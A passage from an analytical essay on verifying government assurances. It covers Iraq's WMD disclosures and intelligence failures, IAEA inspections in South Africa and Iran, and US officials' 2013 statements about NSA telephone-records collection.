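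Iraq made its first admission five weeks before Kamel defected, although his defection is often credited with exposing the programme. The inspectors had published their accounting of the growth medium nearly three months before that admission. In December the United Nations reported that the new disclosures confirmed what UNSCOM had long believed from its own analysis and inspections. UNSCOM was praising its own work, but the inspectors' April report supports the claim. The defection appears to have forced Iraq to disclose the rest, including the bombs and warheads, which it had still been denying three days before Kamel left.

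Kamel's most important statement attracted much less attention. On 22 August he told the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, and two colleagues that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and missile weapons. He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also said Iraq had kept blueprints, production moulds and two missile launchers as a first step towards resuming production. President George W. Bush cited Kamel in a speech making the case against Iraq in October 2002, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited him at the Security Council in February 2003. But Democracy Now! reported that Newsweek later obtained a transcript showing that Kamel had also said the stocks were gone.

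Kamel's testimony was not conclusive. He said Iraq stopped working on the nerve agent VX after its war with Iran ended in 1988, but the captured documents led UNSCOM to conclude that the work continued until December 1990. Still, he had fled the country and said he would work against the regime, so he had little reason to protect it by falsely claiming that it had destroyed its weapons. Later investigators could not question him because, according to Smithson, the regime executed him when he returned to Iraq in February 1996.

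### Weapons destroyed without records

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, largely agreed with Kamel. According to the Robb-Silberman commission's summary of its findings, Saddam expected in 1991 that sanctions would end soon and thought he could hide most of his weapons from the inspectors. The first inspections were far more thorough than he had expected, and that July he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

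The Security Council had required Iraq to disarm under international supervision, so this secret destruction was itself a violation. It also removed the best evidence Iraq could later have offered. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt the programmes, and he and his circle seldom wrote such instructions down. In 1995 Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that the order to destroy the biological weapons had been oral, and none of them seemed able to remember its date. They took inspectors to a site where they said workers had destroyed the warheads, then changed their story.

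Iraq had also falsified its account of the destruction. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles, but it had destroyed only 83. Overstating the number helped conceal that Iraq was producing its own missile engines. Some bombs and warheads that Iraq now described as biological had been declared earlier as chemical weapons, so the revelations of 1995 undermined its chemical weapons accounts too. After this, inspectors had good reason to doubt any figure Iraq gave for weapons it said were gone.

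Saddam had a further reason to leave the matter unclear. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted but feared that Iran would learn how weak he was. Smithson quotes him telling his officers in 1984 that threatening to bomb an enemy could be worth more than bombing him. According to the Survey Group, Iraq sometimes withheld cooperation even when it had nothing incriminating to hide, because effective inspections would have shown Iran that Iraq had no banned weapons.

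The ambiguity confused Saddam's own officers. He did not tell his senior commanders until December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and they were surprised. In March 2003, some still believed he was holding chemical weapons in reserve. An American spy among them might have reported in good faith that the weapons existed.

### The October 2002 estimate

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and nobody replaced them for almost four years. In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry.

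In the resulting document, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They thought that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and that it could make biological agents in mobile plants. Most agencies thought that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile. They also judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, because Iraq was so good at hiding them.

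The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, finding the evidence inadequate. Other agencies considered the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy to be centrifuge parts, but the bureau thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. It also called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

The public version was more confident than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the CIA's public *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) omitted "we judge", which presented an inference as a fact. *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, marks the words in the declassified extracts that were missing from the public version.

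### What inspectors found in 2003 and after

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC used two 1999 reports as the starting point for its list of unresolved questions. One of them covered materials that UNSCOM could not account for. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that such material existed merely because it was unaccounted for, but he did not rule out that it existed.

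Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* compares the American estimate with the inspectors' reports of March 2003. By then the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and UNMOVIC had found no evidence of the alleged mobile biological plants. But Iraq's assurances about missiles were wrong. The inspectors found some that could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had started to destroy them under supervision.

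The IAEA also examined documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The US embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, but the CIA had not authenticated them before President Bush spoke of African uranium in January 2003. British reviewers later judged that intelligence gave Britain good grounds for its own assessment that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, so the forgeries did not settle whether it had.

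After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles, mobile biological plants or substantial chemical stocks. It judged that Iraq had wanted the aluminium tubes for rockets.

But the group concluded that Saddam had been trying to preserve the means to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. So although Iraq was telling the truth in 2003 when it denied developing these weapons, a promise never to develop them again would have deserved little trust.

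### How analysts misread Iraq

The Robb-Silberman commission thought analysts had reason to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and failed to account for old stocks. But over time, the commission found, this suspicion "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them otherwise.

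The British review, led by Lord Butler, found a similar tendency. Butler said that Iraq's record and the agencies' past underestimates had influenced their judgements too much (Acronym Institute, *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'*, 2004). A later British inquiry quotes his finding that analysts had sometimes made worst-case estimates without labelling them as such (*Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*).

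The presumption led the agencies to treat weak evidence as strong. Almost all the intelligence about mobile biological plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. On that basis the agencies moved from judging that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to judging that it *had* them. Three other informants seemed to confirm his story with one report each, but they also proved unreliable. In May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's information fabricated.

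Curveball's false reports about biological weapons also affected the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. The reports changed their minds, because a country that was making and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Readers of the estimate had no way to tell that its conclusion about chemical weapons relied on the one about biological weapons.

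Analysts also dismissed contrary evidence as deception. The aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". Satellite or aerial images from 2001 contradicted Curveball, and analysts attributed that to concealment too. If they treated both finding something and finding nothing as signs of a weapons programme, no inspection could have changed their minds.

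In twelve years the American agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. One senior intelligence officer said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as an exercise in contrarian thinking.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the assessments, though its own interviews suggest that the approaching war could have affected analysts' judgements without anyone ordering a change. An analyst from the Department of Energy denied that there had been any pressure, but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Other analysts said that the approaching war had made them lean towards the worst case, since American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had.

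### Whether to discount a known liar

After Iraq's government had lied about biological weapons for four years, its word alone was no reason to believe it. Saddam could be expected to deny having banned weapons whether or not he had them, so his denial in 2003 should have left an analyst's estimate about where it was.

Treating the denial as a cover story went further, because it meant counting the denial as evidence of guilt. That makes sense only if Iraq would be more likely to deny having weapons when it had them than when it did not.

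The earlier lies mattered because they showed that Iraq would hide a programme if it had one, and that it could fool foreign intelligence agencies. But most of what Iraq concealed in the early 1990s had happened before or during the Gulf War. If the Survey Group was right, by early 1995 Iraq was lying about biological weapons it had already destroyed. Exposing that lie helped establish what Iraq had made in 1990, but didn't show what it had in 2002.

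Inspectors had gathered a good deal of evidence that did not depend on Iraq's word. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 sites with biological equipment or expertise. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* describes this as the only instance of international monitoring in the biological field. The wider monitoring system could catch violations. For example, inspectors discovered, mainly from their cameras, that workers at missile plants were still using machines that UNSCOM had marked for destruction. By 1996 Iraq had lost large quantities of weapons and equipment, although the United Nations (1996) reported that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities" were still unaccounted for. After that year inspectors found no conclusive evidence that Iraq's claims to have disarmed were false.

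Even so, there were serious reasons to keep doubting Iraq. It had blocked inspectors until they could no longer work, and then had almost four years without them. The missing materials also resembled the growth medium missing in 1995, which had been a sign of a weapons programme. In 1995, however, inspectors could explain the gap using the drums, the invented hospital story and the specialised equipment. The 2002 estimate of up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what its factories could have produced. Iraq's undocumented destruction of its weapons could have left similar gaps.

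The intelligence agencies were passing information to UNMOVIC to help it search, so the new inspections gave them a chance to test their beliefs. If inspectors found nothing at a site an informant had named, that was evidence about the informant as well as about Iraq. Butler said he was surprised that British intelligence did not re-evaluate its information as the negative results came in.

Re-evaluating the evidence might not have led analysts to the truth immediately. Suppose an analyst was 90 per cent sure in November 2002 that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding them by March if they existed. The failure to find any should have lowered that figure to about 82 per cent. A second, independent search with the same chance of success would have lowered it to about 69 per cent if it also found nothing. The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, less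 than four months after they had begun, and the invasion followed within days.

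## South Africa and Iran: what nuclear inspectors could certify

Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment work before 1991 because they checked only the material that the government had declared. The IAEA later had to assess two other countries that had done secret nuclear work. South Africa had built six atomic bombs and dismantled them, and it wanted the world to believe that they were gone. Iran denied that it had ever tried to build one.

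Inspectors reached a fairly firm conclusion about South Africa, whose government opened its sites and had kept its production records. In Iran, they measured the declared uranium closely for years, but since June 2025 they have not seen the part closest to weapons grade.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining material that can explode is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent.

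The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to put all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. Each state sends the IAEA a list of its material and facilities. Inspectors visit the declared sites, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). States outside the treaty could accept an older kind of agreement that covered only particular facilities, as South Africa did until 1991.

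The central method is material accounting, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap between a plant's recorded and measured uranium is rarely zero, even when none has been diverted. Uranium sticks to pipes and filters, and every scale and laboratory test has some error. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

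Accounting cannot reveal an undeclared plant, but environmental samples can help. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment, and a laboratory examines the wipes for microscopic particles. A few particles can show that somebody handled enriched uranium in a building, but inspectors first need to know which building to wipe and get permission to enter it.

The IAEA has long had the right to demand a "special inspection" of a site that a state has not declared. It has hardly ever used this right, because the demand could provoke a crisis with the state. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) mentions only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley thinks the agency has in practice forfeited the right. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who worked as an IAEA inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

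PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, recounts how the agency's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led it to seek wider access. The result was the voluntary Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA drew up in 1997. States that accept it also declare some buildings that hold no nuclear material, and inspectors can visit suspicious places without the confrontation of a special inspection. Inspectors still rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to go. Baker found no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol was in force, but his count could not include programmes that nobody has discovered.

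### South Africa's denials

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for use in mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister redirected the work in 1974 towards a small nuclear deterrent. Stumpf (1995), who then headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, dated the official change to about 1977. By the summer of 1977, the country had two test shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert and a complete bomb mechanism without its uranium core.

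A Soviet satellite spotted the Kalahari site, and Moscow warned Western governments. On 8 August Christopher (1977), the acting US secretary of state, told President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, *South African Nuclear Development*, that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari. Two weeks later, in *The President's News Conference*, Carter (1977) relayed the South African government's assurance that it had no nuclear explosives, did "not intend to develop nuclear explosive devices for any purpose" and would never hold a nuclear test in South Africa, and that the Kalahari site was not for nuclear tests. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) cabled similar denials to its embassies.

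Only some of these claims were accurate. South Africa did not yet have a working nuclear explosive, since its enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until January 1978. But it did intend to develop one and had built the Kalahari site to test one. It appears to have kept its promise not to test on its territory, though it retained the option and inspected the shafts again in 1987.

Prime Minister John Vorster repeated the denial in October, in *Letter from South African Prime Minister Vorster to US President Carter* (1977). Vorster had himself approved the explosives programme in 1974, so he must have known the denial was false. Carter had thanked South Africa for its commitment but had also said the United States would keep watching the site closely.

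In April 1978 the South African government adopted a three-stage strategy. First, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps others about them. If that brought no help, it might announce its weapons publicly or test one underground. Stumpf says that the government never went beyond the first stage. In practice, it sometimes still denied having the weapons. Cobb (1990), an American officer, wrote in *Does South Africa Have a Nuclear Bomb in Its Basement?* that South Africans still denied having the capability, and that the major powers let them do so.

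One denial remains partly untested. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, which can be a sign of a nuclear explosion. Stumpf said that South Africa had neither caused it nor helped anyone else to do so. The inspectors' chronology supports his claim that South Africa did not cause the flash, because the country did not complete its first device with a uranium core until that November. The chronology has no bearing on whether South Africa helped another country.

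### Six bombs and a late disclosure

By November 1989 South Africa had completed six gun-type nuclear devices, which fire one piece of uranium into another, and made the uranium core for a seventh. One of the six was suitable only for an underground test. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that September, decided to give them up. A ceasefire had ended the fighting in Angola, and South Africa expected to gain more from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty than from keeping a secret arsenal.

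De Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the weapons in February 1990. Engineers removed the uranium, melted it down and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, moved the last of the weapons uranium on the night of 5 September, and signed a full safeguards agreement on 16 September. In October it gave the IAEA its opening inventory.

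The inventory listed hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but did not indicate what it had been for. South Africa had no legal duty to explain, since the treaty covers only what a state does after joining. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reports that inspectors soon suspected a former weapons programme, mainly because so much of the uranium was in metal form.

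De Klerk announced the programme to Parliament on 24 March 1993 and, according to Stumpf, said that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before joining the treaty. This was true of the highly enriched uranium, without which the devices could not explode. But Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that the rest of each weapon stayed intact in storage until 1993 in case the government wanted to resume the programme. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March, and officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before he invited inspectors in.

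### Checking twenty years of uranium

The IAEA began checking South Africa's inventory in November 1991, well before the announcement. Its member states had asked it to verify that the inventory was complete. The agency published its first findings in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that made reactor fuel, and the history of uranium imports. Safeguards rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

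The inspectors tried to compare the amount of uranium-235 that had entered the pilot plant with the amount that had come out. Enrichment concentrates some of the uranium-235 in the product and leaves the rest in the waste, called depleted uranium, so the two together should contain as much as went in. If the declared product and waste contained less, South Africa might have hidden some of the product.

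The uranium was hard to account for because most of the uranium-235 was in the waste. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more of it than all the highly enriched uranium did. The plant's managers had placed little value on the cylinders, so nobody had analysed their contents precisely. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could therefore make it seem that enough uranium for a bomb was missing. If the cylinders had held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, a 2 per cent error would have produced a discrepancy of 40 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon.

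The balance showed a discrepancy, as did the balance for the fuel plant. The inspectors therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the cylinders. They compared feed and product registers with the plant's electricity use, its shutdowns and the number of enrichment stages running at a given time. To hide a large amount of production, South Africa would have had to alter many kinds of records and keep them consistent over fifteen years. The team found the records consistent with one another and with the declared output, and reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

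The same report also gives reason for caution about the phrase "no evidence". The inspectors had asked to visit Vastrap, where they saw a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide. Their hosts said the air force used it as a store and workshop. The team took environmental samples and again reported "no evidence", this time that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there. The building appears to have been the shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africans built in 1987 over one of the two test shafts.

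The finding was accurate because nobody had ever exploded a bomb there, but for the same reason the inspectors could hardly have used the samples to tell an ordinary air force range from an unused nuclear test site. At Pelindaba, the main nuclear research centre, they also visited an abandoned structure called Building 5000, which their hosts described as a general-purpose laboratory for reactor experiments. Kelley's later history of the weapons programme lists it among the important sites.

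After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors could ask direct questions. They interviewed the programme's principal staff, visited its factories and audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. Armscor had kept a log book for each completed weapon, and the inspectors compared the serial numbers in these books with the surviving parts and the lists of dismantled components. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

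The team also returned to the uranium balance. It examined thousands more operating records, along with technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant, and this work greatly reduced the discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the pilot plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared, and that all the uranium supplied to the weapons programme had been returned.

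### What remained uncertain in South Africa

The evidence against a hidden South African bomb is strong. The plant's capacity, the uranium accounts and the weapon records all fitted the same history, and the government had little to gain from secretly keeping a device. But the IAEA said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent, given the normal uncertainties. Its public report gave no figure for the remaining gap, so an outsider cannot calculate whether it was smaller than the amount of uranium in one weapon's core.

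Several questions also lay beyond the evidence:

- Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices. They had considered it ordinary metal.
- Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first, demonstration device or of the early experimental models.
- South Africa did not let inspectors ask about foreign suppliers or about the missiles and aircraft that might have carried the bombs. Kelley thinks that these limits did not prevent a sound conclusion.
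- The discrepancy at the fuel plant was still unresolved in September 1993.

The inspectors could account for uranium more easily than they could check the programme's history. Stumpf said the bombs followed one another at "an orderly pace". Kelley found that a serious safety defect had stopped production of complete devices between 1982 and 1988, and that most of the usable weapons were built in a rush at the end. This did not change the count of six, but it shows that officials can disclose a programme and still make it sound better than it was.

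The IAEA kept the daily inspection files in Vienna, did not share them with member states, and lost them. A clerk destroyed some of the missing files after they turned up in 2008. Outsiders therefore have to rely on summary reports and the recollections of people such as Kelley, who was the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine the weapon designs.

Inspectors revisited the main sites in 2004 and found no sign that anyone had revived the programme. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records that the IAEA first concluded in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the fullest conclusion the agency gives. South Africa had by then accepted the Additional Protocol. The process had taken nearly two decades, even with a willing government.

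American experts had far less access at Dimona, the reactor that Israel built in the Negev desert with French help. Israel told the United States that the reactor was for peaceful purposes, and the experts visited it almost every year between 1961 and 1969. Israeli officials controlled the dates and the route, the visits were short, and the visitors never saw the underground plant for separating plutonium. They reported no evidence of weapons work. Historians generally believe that Israel assembled its first crude devices in 1967, while the visits were continuing, although Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The experts' reports deserved little weight because they had neither the plant records nor the freedom of movement that inspectors later had in South Africa.

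### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water can be used in reactors that produce plutonium.

The rules that then applied to Iran required it to report a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret did not in itself break them. But Iran had broken other rules by importing uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and by testing centrifuges with uranium at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Inspectors took samples at the workshop in August 2003, after Iran had renovated the rooms, and found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted the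 tests that October.

The samples also show why a positive result needs careful interpretation. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might already have made bomb material. Iran replied that they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and later analysis of parts from Pakistan largely supported this explanation. The particles showed that Iran had made a false declaration, but did not prove that it had made bomb material.

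Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and followed it voluntarily until 2006, but did not ratify it. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days before the American, British and French leaders exposed the site. Iran's assurances that it had reported everything required therefore have a poor record, but its assurance that it was not developing a weapon is a separate matter.

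### Whether the weapons work had stopped

In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme until halting it in autumn 2003. They had moderate confidence that it had not resumed by mid-2007. In 2005 the same agencies had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

The estimate defined the programme narrowly, as weapon design and secret enrichment, and excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz. Many people nevertheless took "halted" to mean that Iran had given up its route to a bomb. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had stopped for a time but said that it had apparently continued since then.

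The IAEA's own assessment, published in December 2015, found that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some further work afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Iran denied ever having had a weapons programme.

The IAEA's finding about Iran was weaker than its finding about South Africa. Iran had extensively altered Parchin, a military base where the agency suspected past explosives tests, before inspectors reached it in 2015. The agency said these alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Its assessment helped bring into force that year's nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its enrichment and again applied the Additional Protocol.

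In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took a large part of Iran's archive of its earlier weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material that April as proof that Iran had lied. The documents described Project Amad, a plan to build five warheads, and discussed how to continue some of the research after it ended. Iran called the documents fabrications, but the US government judged them authentic.

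Inspectors used information from the archive and elsewhere to find traces of processed uranium at places that Iran had not declared. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of these places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The archive was therefore very good evidence that Iran's denials about the past were false, but much weaker evidence that Iran still had a programme in 2018. Most of the archive was compatible with the American judgment that the main effort had stopped in 2003.

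### Enriching uranium and deciding to build a bomb

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, about 90 per cent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 60 per cent without losing any of those seven, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about four more. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent by 13 June 2025. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further.

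Kelley points out that any country complying with its safeguards agreement can in theory possess weapon-grade uranium, and South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of it. A stockpile shows what a government could do and how soon. To make a bomb, Iran would also have to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, and build a reliable system of explosives around it. Engineers can do much of this design work in small laboratories without any nuclear material, so accounting for nuclear material would not detect it. The decision to build a bomb might leave no evidence beyond a conversation among a few leaders.

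In 2025 the parties made claims about different parts of this sequence:

- Iran said that its programme was entirely peaceful, and cited a religious ruling by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, against nuclear weapons.
- The IAEA's board found on 12 June that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations, after years without credible explanations for the uranium traces. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that it did not have "any proof of a systematic effort" to move to a weapon.
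- Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified in March that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the programme suspended in 2003. She added that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without such weapons. In June Trump said that she was wrong and that Iran had been very close to having one.
- Netanyahu said on 13 June that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons.

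Most of these claims are compatible. Iran could have been weeks from having weapon-grade uranium without having decided to make a bomb. The conflict was over Netanyahu's claim of recent weapons work, which outsiders could not test because Israel did not publish enough evidence. Gabbard's testimony did not settle the question either, because intelligence agencies might miss a secret decision.

### After the strikes

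Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American forces attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

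The IAEA has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors confirm that today's stock is the one they checked before. Its report of 1 September 2026 still gave the June 2025 figure of 440.9 kilograms because the agency could not establish how much uranium there now was, in what form, or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That month, Grossi told the agency's board that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

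Iran replied that it was "irrational" to expect routine inspections under "continuous aggression", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by its state broadcaster, PressTV. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that in November Iran also objected to an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's statements that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites. The only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

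Those inspections provide almost no information about the missing uranium. Iran's refusal to account for it is also hard to interpret. A government building a bomb would hide the material, but so might one that expected its enemies to attack any place it disclosed. The refusal leaves a serious gap in verification but, by itself, is only weak evidence that Iran has decided to build a weapon.

If Iran readmits the inspectors, they will have to find and measure whatever survived the bombing and estimate what did not. In South Africa the IAEA took 21 months to reach a satisfactory uranium balance, even though the plants were intact, the records had survived and the government cooperated. In Iran some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and even if Iran reports honestly, the amount left unaccounted for could be large enough to conceal material for a bomb.

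## US government assurances about mass surveillance, 2013 and 2026

Governments also give assurances to their own citizens. On 12 March 2013 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. It had been doing so for more than a decade. In February 2026 the Pentagon said that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. No public evidence contradicts that statement. However, the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to prohibit that use, and the resulting dispute is still in the courts.

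Neither case involved foreign inspectors. The American senators and judges who knew about the surveillance were best placed to check Clapper's answer, but they could not discuss it in public.

### The telephone-records programme

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on President George W. Bush's authority alone. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government ask a court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. That court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, meets in secret and at the time usually heard only the government's side. It accepted that all the records were relevant because investigators would need some of them, and it renewed its orders about every 90 days.

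Under these orders, telephone companies sent the NSA daily records of their customers' calls, including calls within the United States. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

Analysts could start a database search only from a phone number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each phone has contact with 75 others, the third step alone reaches more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). In 2012 analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers, so they never looked at most of the records the agency held. Officials could therefore tell themselves that the NSA had stored Americans' records without really "collecting" them.

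### A question from someone who knew the answer

Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme from classified briefings, but secrecy rules barred him from revealing it. In 2011 he had warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not describe the interpretation.

Wyden's question in 2013 followed an earlier denial by General Keith Alexander, the head of the NSA. Alexander had told a conference that stories of the agency holding millions of "dossiers" on people were false, a statement Clapper (2013) later quoted in a letter to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein. Wyden said he did not know what "dossier" meant here. He had asked Alexander in private and received no satisfactory answer, so he sent Clapper's office his question a day before the hearing, according to MPR News'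 *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013).

Wyden then asked Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. When Wyden pressed him, he replied, "Not wittingly," and added that the agency might do so inadvertently.

The other members of the committee could also have known that Clapper's answer was wrong. In *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, FAS pointed out that the committee let the answer stand uncorrected. Clapper wrote in his letter that his staff had acknowledged the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but the public heard nothing. The senators' silence was no evidence of whether the answer was true, because the rules required them to keep quiet about the programme either way, though a citizen watching the hearing might have taken it as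 confirmation.

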